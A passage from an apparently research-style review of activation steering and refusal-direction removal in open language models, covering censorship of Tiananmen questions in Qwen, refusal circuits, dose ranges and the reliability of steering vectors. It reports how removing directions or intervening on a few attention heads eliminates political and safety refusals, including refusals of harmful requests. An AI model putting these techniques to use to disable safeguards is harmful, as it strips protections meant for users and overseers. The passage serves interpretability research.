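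The errors fit this account. The vector points from questions about other subjects towards questions about Chinese politics, because Frank built it from that contrast. Reversing its component therefore pushes the activation away from China. Pearl Harbor and Waterloo are plausible answers if the activation reaching the later layers still encodes a question about a famous historical event, but also strongly encodes that the event did not happen in China. On this reading, Frank's prompts mixed topic with policy, and the model might store the two separately.

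Matching the topics more closely may not solve the problem. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) tested this approach on the general refusal direction of a small model, Qwen 3.5 2B. The topic-matched contrasts produced no direction that worked, while contrasts with unrelated prompts eliminated refusal.

The best evidence against a strict version of entanglement comes from Frank's follow-up, in which he subtracted a fixed multiple of a mean-difference vector from Qwen3-8B's activations instead of removing each prompt's component. Without the intervention, the model refused all eight of his Tiananmen questions. As he raised the dose, its responses went from refusals to evasions to answers that the judges classed as factual, and by a dose of 35 it refused none of the questions. One answer at a dose of 50 began by placing "significant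 political events" at Tiananmen Square in Beijing in 1989, which is vague but gives the right place and year.

These doses are on a different scale from the earlier ones, so comparing them takes some guesswork. At the last layer, a dose of 50 lowered the average score of the Tiananmen questions from about 164 to 34, which is still positive but below the roughly 110 that Frank reports for harmless controls. At the layer where he subtracted the vector, the sign may well have flipped. If the vector has a length of 1 and a question's score starts at 8, a dose of 35 lowers the score to −27, the same result as removal at a dose of about 4.4. The model would then have tolerated a moderate reversal, and the wrong events in the earlier experiment would have to come from larger doses, other layers or a different vector.

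Accounts of the wrong event might also have been there all along. Three AI judges sorted the answers in the follow-up into six categories: refusal, evasion, state-aligned, factual, harmful guidance and incoherent. None of these was meant for a fluent account of the wrong event, so a judge could have called it factual. The judges were unanimous on 83 per cent of the answers they classed as factual, but they could have agreed on that label even when an answer described the wrong event.

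The models may also really differ. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares two model families from which the same developer had removed refusal directions by the same method. The edit made both more optimistic in an unrelated decision task, but it raised expressed confidence in one family and lowered it in the other. The unmodified models had refused none of their 10,800 decisions, so these changes did not come from answers that had previously been refused. If one method can have opposite side effects in two families, Qwen3-8B could also lose facts under a removal that leaves GLM's facts intact.

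Overshoot along a vector that contains topic as well as policy looks like the better explanation. It accounts for the foreign events and is compatible with the same model's factual answers under a different intervention. Showing entanglement in Frank's sense would require wrong events at a dose of 1 or below, from a vector that does not contrast China with elsewhere. He has not run that test. It would need only a few dozen questions, with people checking the answers for wrong events and reporting the results for each dose separately.

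### One direction for many topics

The choice of questions used to build the direction also affected how well removal worked. Frank reports that removing a direction built from Tiananmen questions alone cut refusals from about 100 per cent to zero. Removing one built from eight topics cut them by only about 4 points in his summary, or from 23.6 to roughly 18.4 per cent in his figures for layer 12. He also states that removing the political direction ended refusals entirely in every model, which seems to conflict with the eight-topic result but presumably refers to a different vector.

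The two results come from different tests. The model initially refused nearly all the Tiananmen questions, and half of them overlapped with the training set. It refused 17 of the 72 questions in the larger set, and the broad direction removed about four of those refusals, which is still a poor result for a vector meant to represent censorship in general.

Frank thinks the broad direction captures a signal spread over many topics and so dilutes the effect on each. Averaging directions that differ between topics would have this effect. A simpler cause may be that the model answers most of the sensitive questions. In the follow-up, which covered 15 topics in English, Qwen3-8B refused all eight questions about Tiananmen, one about Falun Gong and none on the other 13 topics. A mean difference over such a set mostly compares answered questions about China with answered questions about other places.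 Weighting prompts by refusal score, as García-Ferrero and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

Frank also tried the Qwen3-8B direction in GLM-4-9B, where it reduced refusals from five to four out of 48. Its cosine similarity with GLM's own political direction was 0.004. He counts this as evidence that different laboratories build different routing. But there is no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same coordinates, so the vectors would probably look unrelated even if both models censored in exactly the same way. A fair test would require first learning a mapping from one model's activations to the other's. Frank could not try the transfer in DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini because their activations, with 3,584 and 3,072 entries, differ in size from Qwen3-8B's.

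In Qwen3-8B, Frank found that the political and safety directions are almost perpendicular. With 120 pairs of safety prompts, their cosine similarity stayed between 0.02 and 0.06 at every depth he measured, and DeepSeek-R1-7B, Phi-4-mini and Yi-1.5-9B gave similar results. Even so, political and safety refusals do not seem to be independent. When García-Ferrero and colleagues steered two smaller Qwen models against political refusals, they also weakened the models' safety refusals, and Frank believes that removing the safety direction from Qwen3-8B lifts some political censorship.

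The most likely reason is that Frank's vectors compare kinds of question. One compares questions about China with questions on other subjects, and the other compares harmful questions with harmless ones. These directions can be perpendicular even if questions about China and harmful questions trigger the same refusal a few layers later. Frank suspects such an interaction at the routing stage, which cannot be detected from the angle between two directions.

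## Tracing how a detected topic becomes a censored answer

Researchers use circuit tracing to find which parts of a network produce a behaviour, usually by changing one component at a time and measuring the effect. The order of those parts matters more for steering than their number does. If many components respond to the same signal, a vector that changes the signal before they use it can control them all, but a vector added afterwards has to cancel what each of them has already contributed.

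Frank reports an arrangement of this kind in *How Alignment Routes*, the follow-up to his removal experiments. In Qwen3-8B, a signal that the topic is sensitive forms by layers 15 and 16. An attention head in layer 17 then helps start a refusal, and later components strengthen it. His evidence that many components contribute to the refusal is stronger than that for the role of that particular head.

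### Finding the heads

Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, and each head adds its output to the residual stream. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads across all its layers. L17.H17 means head 17 in layer 17.

Frank paired sensitive questions with controls of the same form, such as a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and one about the Berlin Wall in the same year. He used 24 pairs to find candidate heads and 120 pairs, covering 15 topics, to test them.

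His first method measures how far each head pushes the model directly towards a refusal. Leaving out normalisation, the score is

attribution = x · (r̄ − a)

Here x is the head's output, r̄ is the average of the final matrix's rows for a set of refusal tokens, and a is the row for the first meaningful token of the control answer. He subtracted each head's score on the control question from its score on the sensitive one. Heads in the last layers ranked highest, while L17.H17 ranked only 292nd on the 120 pairs.

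Direct attribution misses heads that work by changing what later heads do. Suppose one head adds 0.01 to the refusal score but causes three later heads to add 1 each. Removing it would lower the score by 3.01, but direct attribution measures only the 0.01.

Frank therefore reversed the component along the sensitivity direction inside each candidate head, using a dose of 5, and checked whether the control answer became more likely after the sensitive question. Heads in layers 22 and 23 had the largest effects. L22.H7 closed 8.8 per cent of the gap between the two questions, while L17.H17 came sixth with 1.8 per cent.

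He then took the ten heads with the largest effects and swapped their activations between the two questions in each pair. Let ℓ(s) be the average negative log-probability per token of the control answer after the sensitive question, and ℓ(c) the same quantity after the control question. Lower values mean that the model finds the answer more likely. Averaged over the pairs, the measures are

gap = ℓ(s) − ℓ(c)

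necessity = [ℓ(s) − ℓ(s, with the head's activation from c)] / gap

sufficiency = [ℓ(c, with the head's activation from s) − ℓ(c)] / gap

Suppose the answer about the Berlin Wall scores 1 after its own question and 3 after the Tiananmen question, a gap of 2. If swapping in one head's activation from the Berlin Wall question lowers the score after the Tiananmen question from 3 to 2.98, that head has a necessity of 1 per cent. If the reverse swap raises the score after the Berlin Wall question from 1 to 1.01, the head has a sufficiency of 0.5 per cent.

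L17.H17 had a necessity of 1.13 per cent and a sufficiency of 0.34 per cent, the strongest combination among the ten heads Frank swapped. He randomly flipped the signs of the effects 10,000 times, and none of the results matched it. The effect is therefore unlikely to be chance, but replacing the head's activation leaves almost 99 per cent of the gap in place. Some of the 1,142 heads he did not swap might have larger effects.

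Finally, he set the head's output to zero and measured direct attribution again. Five of six later heads contributed less towards refusal. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, removing L17.H17 reduced the later heads' contributions by 10.5 per cent, compared with an average of 3.9 per cent for ten random heads at similar depths. The largest reduction from removing any of those random heads was 7.7 per cent, only slightly less than for L17.H17.

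Frank calls L17.H17 a gate and the later heads amplifiers. He repeated the analysis in Phi-4-mini and in Google's Gemma-2-2B.

| Model | Gate candidate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads that pushed less towards refusal without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L17.H17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | L13.H7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | L13.H2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

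The exceptions make it less clear that the gate sets off a chain of amplifiers. In Phi-4-mini, the head he names as the top amplifier, L16.H13, pushed more towards refusal after he removed the gate. Other parts of the network may compensate for the loss, or that head may not depend on the gate at all.

### Topic and policy in the swap test

The swap test does not cleanly separate censorship from a change of subject. It scores the answer to the control question, and an answer about the Berlin Wall is unlikely after a question about Tiananmen whether or not the model censors anything. A head that only carried the subject of the question would therefore test as both necessary and sufficient.

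Refusals are also rare, which makes this worse. AI judges classed only 9 of Qwen3-8B's 120 unsteered answers as refusals. In a separate run on 120 political questions, an automatic check also found 9, but one human rater counted 22 and another 44. Even by the highest count, the model answered most of the questions, so the average gap, like Frank's broad political vector, may reflect topic more than policy.

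Two other results link L17.H17 more closely to censorship. First, its attention concentrates on the sensitive word in sensitive questions, but on punctuation in controls of the same form. If the head carried any subject, it should also have attended to the control subject "Berlin Wall". Second, the removal test scores refusal tokens directly, although it still compares them with the start of the control answer. Neither result rules out that the head responds to China in general.

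A better set of pairs could come from Frank's data. Qwen3-8B refused all eight questions about Tiananmen, while the judges classed all eight of its answers about the Cultural Revolution as factual. Pairing those two topics would keep the country and the kind of history similar while changing the policy. A head that still passed the swap test would be a much better candidate for routing.

Attention heads also account for only part of the computation. Feed-forward blocks supply about 23 per cent of the direct attribution across the 120 pairs, and about 61 per cent on prompts about a single topic. In another swap test, which measured movement along the sensitivity direction, the most important feed-forward layers had effects of 5.2 to 8.7, compared with about 2 for L17.H17. The comparison is uneven because a whole layer is much larger than one head, but much of the routing may happen in blocks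 that Frank has not analysed in detail.

### From internal scores to refusals

A small change in an internal score may not change what the model writes. In his best test of the written answers, Frank gave Phi-4-mini harmful requests and intervened on different groups of heads. Human raters judged 33 answers for each group without knowing which group an answer came from.

| Heads changed in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
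|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate, L13.H7 | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

Changing ten of the model's 768 heads was enough to remove most refusals, while changing the gate alone made no clear difference. Refusal in this model therefore depends on a small but scattered set of heads. Which heads are changed seems to matter more than how many, since changing the group of 26 had less effect than changing the group of ten. In Gemma-2-2B, intervening on all the selected groups of heads reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29, according to an automatic count.

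The ten-head result is about safety refusals in an American model. No equivalent test with human raters shows that a group of heads controls political refusals in Qwen3-8B. Frank does not claim that the Phi-4-mini result confirms the finding about L17.H17.

Individual heads also seem to matter less in larger models. Frank compared four pairs of models, each from a single generation, and the strongest single-head intervention had a smaller effect on the larger model in every pair. In the Qwen2.5 pair, the change in the control answer's log-probability fell from 0.906 per token at 7 billion parameters to 0.016 at 72 billion. The drop in Qwen3 was slight, from 0.137 at 8 billion to 0.105 at 32 billion. Editing one head would probably do little to lift censorship in a large model. A steering vector doesn't have this problem, because it changes the input to every later head at once. García-Ferrero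 and colleagues got their best result in a model with 80 billion parameters.

### Many components, one direction

Two studies of harmful requests help explain how one vector can control a process spread across the model. One examines the components that build the refusal direction, and the other traces an added vector through later layers.

The usual way to remove the refusal direction is to take it out of the residual stream at one layer. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) looked for a set of individual attention and feed-forward components where removing the direction from their outputs would have the same effect. In Qwen3-4B, removing it from 11 of the 39 components before that layer gave 91 per cent of the usual effect. Across four models, removing it from between 28 and 48 per cent of the components gave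 88 to 101 per cent of the usual effect.

Removing the direction from only the other 28 components in Qwen3-4B still produced harmful answers about 35 per cent of the time. Two of the feed-forward layers in the main set pushed against refusal on average. All these contributions add up in the residual stream, so a single removal at the right layer cancels them all, however many there are.

Siu and colleagues also found that damage can depend on where an experimenter removes a direction. In Phi-4-mini, removing it from every earlier component lowered the model's score by 22 points on a test of general knowledge and by 28 points on school mathematics. Removing it from 11 selected components, using only about half of the vector's entries, lowered each score by 2 points or less and kept 93 per cent of the effect on refusal. A direction that looks badly entangled in the residual stream as a whole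 may be much less entangled in the components that matter for the behaviour. The same approach might preserve the facts that Qwen3-8B lost when Frank removed its political direction, but so far the evidence covers only harmful requests.

Cheng and colleagues studied the other half of the process in models including Qwen3-8B. They ran each model with and without a refusal vector, estimated how much of the difference passed through each connection between components, and kept the most important connections. In Qwen3-8B, about 8 per cent of the connections after the steering layer reproduced 85 per cent of the vector's effect on the choice of tokens. The corresponding shares of connections were 10 per cent in a Gemma model and 11 per cent in a Llama model.

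The researchers also trained two more refusal vectors by different methods in the Gemma and Llama models. The vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections they used overlapped by about 90 per cent or more when the researchers compared a smaller set with a larger one. A set found with one vector also worked for the others. Nearly perpendicular vectors can therefore act through much the same components, as the political and safety directions in Qwen3-8B may do.

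The added vector acts through the feed-forward blocks as well as through attention. When Cheng and colleagues stopped it from reaching the feed-forward blocks directly, steering lost about 45 per cent of its performance on average. Refusal steering therefore works even though some of its effect passes through the gated, nonlinear units in those blocks.

The timing in Qwen3-8B fits this account. Frank applied the model's final matrix to the activations at each layer to see which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. Refusal tokens first appeared at layer 24, for 7 per cent of the political questions, and appeared for 17 per cent at layers 34 and 35. A vector added at layer 16 therefore acts before refusal tokens appear.

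### The working range of doses

Frank's steering test supports the idea that one direction can control a distributed process. He applied the vector at the layer where the sensitivity signal forms, and refusals of the eight Tiananmen questions fell from 100 per cent to zero by a dose of 35. If L17.H17 were the only route to refusal, removing that head ought to work as well, but a vector can influence all the routes that start from the same signal.

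This is the most direct evidence that a simple vector can end a refusal that Qwen3-8B otherwise gives every time. It covers only one topic, and AI judges decided what counted as a refusal. Frank had people check a sample of the labels from the whole dose experiment. They found that the judges were about 97 per cent accurate on Qwen3-8B's refusals but had missed some. Correcting for the missed refusals raised the estimated refusal rate over all doses from 4.7 to 7.9 per cent. The check was too small to confirm the result at any single dose, so the true number of refusals at a dose of 35 might not be zero.

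Adding the vector had a less uniform effect. Frank tested this on the control questions, which were about matters outside China, again with eight per topic. By a dose of 50, the model refused six of the eight controls for internal Party politics, six for Xinjiang and four for the Great Firewall. It never refused the controls for Hong Kong or Falun Gong, but the judges labelled answers to them as state-aligned.

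The vector may add a signal that the topic is sensitive, while the policy the later layers apply would depend on the rest of the question. A constant vector would then be controlling input-dependent routing. But the judges were unanimous on only 45 per cent of the answers they called state-aligned, and it is unclear what that label means for a question about another country. Some controls may also have started closer to a refusal than others, which would give them different thresholds even if the vector pushed them all equally.

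These thresholds set a lower limit on the useful dose. There is also an upper limit, above which the text breaks down or a new error replaces the old one, as expected from the mathematics of large doses. The range between these limits is the dose band. It can differ between topics, so a single dose may be too weak for one topic and too strong for another. An average over many topics can hide both failures.

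### Trained templates in Qwen3.5-9B

Stopping a model from refusing is easier than replacing a state-aligned answer, and circuit tracing has mostly studied refusal. Frank's attribution method measures how strongly attention heads push a model towards refusal tokens. The strongest head's push was much smaller in Qwen3.5-9B than in Qwen3-8B. Qwen3.5-9B still censors, but it gives state-aligned answers instead of refusing, and a method based on refusal tokens cannot show how a model produces those answers.

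A self-published 2026 study examines this harder case in Qwen3.5-9B. It describes three directions, one each for the topic, the refusal and the style of the answer. Steering along them in the middle layers could control the model, but only within a range of strengths. Beyond that range, the model denied the event, gave propaganda or became incoherent, rather than becoming steadily more truthful.

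The study explains the denials and propaganda as trained templates, meaning stock forms of reply the model learned during chat training. Refusal is one template and flat denial is another, so steering the model away from refusal can lead it to denial instead. An experimenter who counted only refusals would see a perfect score at a steering strength where the model was denying that a massacre took place.

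The model seems to have learned the facts before chat training. According to a passage from the study that a reader quoted on Hacker News, the base model gives accurate answers about Tiananmen and other censored topics when it continues a text. This agrees with evidence from other Qwen models that later training suppresses facts the model has already learned.

This study deserves less weight than the others. Its pseudonymous author, s314, said on Hacker News that they had used several AI prompts to turn the raw results into the post and had checked the text against the experimental outputs. The author sees steering as a way to test an explanation of the model and thinks there are better ways to remove censorship. The results are useful mainly because they cover state-aligned answers, which Frank's tracing leaves largely unexplained.

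The study's most informative result for steering comes from the later layers, where the verdict was repeated very widely. Replacing three coordinates of the activation there changed the outcome in only 7 per cent of cases, while replacing the whole activation changed it in 31 per cent.

Using more than three directions would not have solved the problem, because even a complete replacement worked only 31 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for three directions. The activations at other tokens probably still carried the verdict, and attention could bring it back. The same model responded to steering in its middle layers, so an experimenter who tried only late layers could easily blame entanglement or nonlinearity for a failure caused by steering too late.

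## How reliable steering vectors are across other behaviours

Tests on dozens of other behaviours, from sycophancy to talking like a pirate, show that steering vectors are unreliable in general. In one large set of multiple-choice tests, vectors pushed about a third of inputs the wrong way. Failures on political censorship may therefore need no special explanation. However, none of these tests covered censored topics, so they indicate how often to expect a failure but don't explain why a particular vector failed on Tiananmen.

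### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early studies mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each input separately. They built mean-difference vectors for 40 data sets, most of them from a collection of questions that a language model had written to test chat models' personalities, opinions and risky tendencies. Each question had two possible answers. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat, each at one layer.

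For each question, they computed

m = score of the answer that shows the behaviour − score of the other answer

where the scores are the model's outputs before softmax. They measured m at seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call steerability. If m is −2 at a dose of −1, −1 without steering and 0 at a dose of 1, the slope is 1 and the vector works as intended. If the slope is negative, the vector makes the behaviour less likely. Tan and colleagues call this anti-steerability.

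Slopes varied widely within every data set, and in several, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector pushed the model's answers the wrong way. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would also do this on about half of the questions, so a rate near 50 per cent may mean that the vector did not capture the behaviour.

The vector may also favour a particular form of answer. Suppose it adds 0.5 to the score of whichever answer shows the behaviour and 1 to the score of "Yes". Then m rises by 1.5 when "Yes" shows the behaviour and falls by 0.5 when "No" does. If the questions are evenly split between the two cases, m rises by 0.5 on average, but it falls on half of the questions.

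Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind even though they had balanced the answers in the training questions. On some data sets, models were easier to steer towards A, and on others towards B. These biases explained much of the variation in some data sets and little in others. A vector biased towards "Yes" could correct a model's false "No" about the shootings in Beijing but also change its correct "No" when asked whether the protests ended peacefully.

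This evidence points mainly to bad estimation, one of the five causes of failure set out earlier. For behaviours that hardly responded to steering, Tan and colleagues also suggest that the model may not represent the behaviour linearly, or that the data set may combine several behaviours that the model treats separately.

Data sets that were easier to steer in one model tended to be easier in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean an identical order). Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the data set. Political censorship may be different because it depends on how each developer trained its model.

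Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually also worked on prompts with an added instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, although less well on average. The rank correlation between how well vectors worked in the two settings was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. These results support the linear representation hypothesis for the behaviours that steer well. The hypothesis holds that the same direction works across contexts, which is a stronger claim than local linearity, since any smooth function is approximately linear over a short enough distance.

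Steering vectors transferred somewhat less well when the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings. This is a concern for censorship because an experimenter may build an honesty vector from topics the model is already honest about, such as blue whales, and then apply it to questions the model answers dishonestly, such as those about Xinjiang.

Braun reran 36 of the data sets on the same Llama model and found that a dose of 1 lowered m for about a third of the questions, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across data sets. Azizi and colleagues, citing Tan and colleagues, say that vectors shift 30 to 50 per cent of inputs the wrong way, but this overstates the problem for the behaviours that steer best.

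### What predicts a vector's success

Braun's case that nonlinear representation makes steering unreliable rests on two measurements of the training activations, each of which helps to predict whether a vector will work. For each pair of prompts, let Δ be the difference between the two activations, so that the steering vector v is the average of all the Δs. His first predictor is the average cosine similarity between Δ and v. If all the Δs have the same length, this average equals

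length of v / length of Δ

because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. In the data sets that steered best, a typical Δ was about twice as long as v, which would give an average similarity of about 0.5. In the worst, it was more than four times as long, which would give less than 0.25. Even for the best behaviours, then, most of what distinguished the two prompts in a pair was not common to the other pairs.

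His second predictor measures how well the vector separates the two classes of activations:

d′ = gap between the class averages along v / typical spread within a class

Both predictors correlated with larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. Braun acknowledges that the correlations do not establish a cause.

His experiment with different training prompts complicates the first predictor. He built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. These additions made the Δs agree more closely, and a vector built from only a few pairs was already close to the final one. But no kind of prompt clearly produced better steering than the others, and the vectors from each kind pushed between 29 and 43 per cent of questions the wrong way. The Δs may have agreed more closely because every pair contained the same instructions, rather than because the vector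 captured the behaviour better.

The seven kinds of prompt produced different vectors, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. The vectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same data sets, which suggests that some behaviours are hard to steer however the training prompts are worded. But their effects on individual questions were much less closely related, and some were negatively correlated. If one vector pushes a question the wrong way, another vector for the same behaviour may therefore push it the right way, so part of the failure comes from the particular vector used.

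Braun also looked for other directions that might separate the two classes, including one from linear discriminant analysis. Like the ridge method that García-Ferrero and colleagues used on political refusals, this analysis accounts for how much the activations vary in each direction. The direction it found separated the classes completely, even in an example that steered badly. This shows little about linearity, because Braun measured separation on the same 1,000 activations he had used to find the direction. Frank's probes were similarly uninformative, since they fitted even shuffled labels. Braun did not try steering with the new direction, so it is not known whether it would work better.

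*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no relationship between the separation of positive and negative examples and steering success (r = −0.045). This seems to contradict Braun's second predictor. Gao and colleagues cite this result and Braun's as evidence that such predictors are unreliable.

However, Bas and Novak measured the gap between the averages without dividing it by the spread. A behaviour with a gap of 6 and a spread of 6 has a d′ of 1, while one with a gap of 3 and a spread of 1 has a d′ of 3. The first scores higher on Bas and Novak's measure and the second on Braun's. The studies also used different models and scored success differently, so both results could be right.

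### Dispositions and knowledge

Bas and Novak's results for different kinds of behaviour are more relevant to suppressed facts. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15, using 200 examples for each behaviour, and GPT-4.1 scored how well the answers showed the target trait, from 0 to 100. They compared steering with telling the same model to adopt the trait.

| Kind of behaviour | Example | Steering | Prompting |
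|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Manipulation | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering matched prompting on general dispositions but did much worse when the model had to draw on particular knowledge. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector cannot easily supply knowledge that is not already active in the context. Lower text quality may also have contributed, since answers in the style of public figures deteriorated at lower steering strengths than the others. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones.

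Steering did badly when answers had to contain specific facts, as they must when the goal is to bring out suppressed ones. But a censored model already has those facts, so the vector may only need to change its disposition to state them. Casademunt and colleagues' honesty vector contained nothing about China, yet it brought out many more true facts in Qwen3-32B.

Steering a disposition can also make a model less accurate. In Bas and Novak's tests, a hallucination vector raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points compared with prompting. Steering can apparently make a model invent things quite easily, so a vector for censored topics that overlaps with the hallucination vector could replace refusals with made-up answers.

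### How much the settings matter

A steering vector may fail only because the experimenter added it at the wrong strength or built it from the wrong parts of the model. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested this in up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They did not use mean-difference vectors, but one of their three methods, the function vector, also adds a fixed vector to the residual stream.

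To make a function vector, an experimenter gives the model prompts with worked examples of a task, such as naming the capitals of countries. The experimenter averages each selected attention head's output over these prompts, then sums the averages. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples should make the model perform the task. To use a task vector, the experimenter instead replaces the activation at one layer with an activation from a prompt that contains examples.

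Da Silva and colleagues tested 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. They compared each result with the model's accuracy when the prompt contained five worked examples. The table gives the percentage of model and task combinations that reached each level.

| Share of five-example accuracy reached | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, searched settings | Task vector |
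|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| At least 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The search more than doubled the share of combinations that reached 90 per cent. All three columns use the best layer for each combination, so the gain came from varying the number of attention heads and the dose. The searched figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best score from many settings, with only 50 test words per task.

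In Mistral 7B, the factual recall vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 attention heads, and it kept improving up to 512. The default for a model of this size was 2 or 16 heads, so an experimenter who used it would have concluded that a fixed vector could not bring out these facts.

Even after the search, about a quarter of the combinations did not reach half of the five-example accuracy. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures but found no feature that explained which ones steered badly. Their results support bad estimation as a common cause of failure but leave many failures unexplained.

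Their third method, DoLa, aims to bring out true answers by comparing the model's token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier one. It does not use a vector, but it too worked well on the models its inventors chose and poorly on others. On TruthfulQA, it clearly helped only the first Llama model and Pythia, while the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B fell from 44 to 39 per cent. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* similarly criticises the whole field for testing steering methods mostly on data sets designed for them and seldom on common benchmarks.

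The amount of training data also affects the usable dose. Bas and Novak found that a vector for a vegan persona worked best at a low dose when built from few examples, while vectors built from more examples kept improving as the dose rose, until the text broke down. Braun found that for most of his data sets, it took about 100 pairs to build a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to one built from 500 pairs. Frank used only 24 pairs for his main political direction, which may be too few to capture all the ways a model censors.

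### Removing the sharp part of a vector

To find the small component whose removal improves steered text, Azizi and colleagues define a loss, L(v), as the average of −log p(y), where y is a first token that signals the wanted behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They call the Hessian of this loss the steering Hessian. It measures how sharply the loss curves as the vector v changes in each direction.

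The directions with the most curvature are called sharp, and those with the least are called flat. Azizi and colleagues estimated the 15 sharpest directions from 12 prompts, which took about 40 seconds per layer, and subtracted the part of v that lay along them:

v(cleaned) = v − (part of v along the sharp directions)

If that part makes up 5 per cent of the vector's squared length, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is √0.95, or about 0.97. The change is small, but its effects can accumulate as the model generates text, because each token affects the ones that follow.

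The team tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The cleaned vector did better than the original in all 25 comparisons of generated text, which covered sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. The largest gains were in refusal. Without steering, the Qwen model refused 78 per cent of harmful requests. The original vector, meant to strengthen refusal, cut this to between 36 and 44 per cent, depending on the layer, while the cleaned vectors raised it to between 88 and 98 per cent. Reversing the original vector at one of these layers produced a refusal rate of only 68 per cent, so pointing the wrong way does not fully explain its failure.

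Azizi and colleagues attribute these failures to input dependence, but the cleaned vector is also the same for every prompt. Since it worked, a good fixed vector existed in these cases, and the usual method had not found it.

A comparison with the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues supports this interpretation. The team had built each original vector from only 20 pairs of examples, while the Arditi direction comes from a larger set of prompts and a more careful selection. Without any cleaning, the Arditi direction produced refusals 100 per cent of the time, and it had about half as much of its squared length along the sharp directions as the original vector. Cleaning raised the original vector's refusal rate from 92 to 100 per cent in Qwen and from 86 to 94 per cent in Llama.

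The original Qwen vector did far better in that comparison than in the main test, where it gave 44 per cent at the same layer, so something other than the layer must have differed. The main test used a dose of 5, which the team chose to put the model's safety training under stress, so the size of the gain from cleaning may depend heavily on the test conditions.

Cleaning does not clearly solve anti-steering. The team also tested vectors made only from the flattest directions. Even at the best layer for each task, the share of inputs they counted as anti-steered ranged from zero for sentiment to 71 per cent for refusal, both in Qwen.

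These rates are not comparable with those of Tan and colleagues. Azizi and colleagues' formula counts an input as anti-steered if the unwanted token is still more probable than the wanted one after steering, even if the vector has narrowed the gap. That would explain why random vectors had rates of 60 to 86 per cent in most conditions, although they should push only about half of the inputs the wrong way.

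The method might help with censorship, since Qwen2.5-7B gave state-aligned answers to nearly all of Frank's questions in Chinese. However, choosing a target token would be harder. "Great" is a reasonable sign of positive sentiment, but an accurate answer about Tiananmen and a false one can begin with the same word.

### Several directions for refusal

Two findings are evidence that refusal is multidimensional. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones, each made up of all the positive combinations of several directions. Different kinds of refusal also have separate directions, which have similar effects when added, but deleting any one of them does not remove all refusal.

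Suppose, for example, that an activation has only two entries and the model refuses whenever either is above 1. Adding (2, 0) or (0, 2) to a harmless prompt at (0, 0) makes the model refuse it, so the two directions seem interchangeable. But the model may also refuse two other prompts for different reasons, one at (3, 0) and the other at (0, 3). Removing the first direction moves the first prompt to (0, 0), where the model no longer refuses it, but leaves the second at (0, 3), where the model still does.

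Removing the average of the two directions, (0.71, 0.71), works even worse. It moves the prompts to (1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5), so the model refuses both. But adding the fixed vector (−2, −2) moves them to (1, −2) and (−2, 1), and the model answers both. In this example, refusal has two directions and follows a nonlinear rule, yet adding one fixed vector stops it. Evidence that refusal is multidimensional therefore counts more strongly against removing a single direction than against adding a well-chosen vector.

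Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. This supports entanglement as a cause of failure, because one vector can mix the two, much as Frank's political vector may mix topic and policy. But their evidence comes from harmful requests, and political refusals may have a different structure. State-aligned answers are less likely to fit this explanation, because the model does not refuse at all.

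### Why one vector works on one prompt and fails on the next

Gao and colleagues attribute uneven results to overlapping concepts, and they also describe how a vector can go wrong on a particular prompt. For each prompt, they imagine an axis running from the current activation to one that would produce a fluent answer with the wanted concept. A real steering vector is averaged over many prompts, so it usually points slightly off this axis, and the effect of the off-axis part depends on the prompt.

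Suppose the ideal move for one prompt is (3, 0), and two steering vectors, (3, 1) and (3, −1), each have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the sideways part of the first vector, (0, 1), adds more of the wanted concept than of all the others combined, the concept appears sooner. The sideways part of the second vector, (0, −1), points the opposite way, so it delays or suppresses the concept. The two vectors can swap roles for another prompt with a different mixture of concepts.

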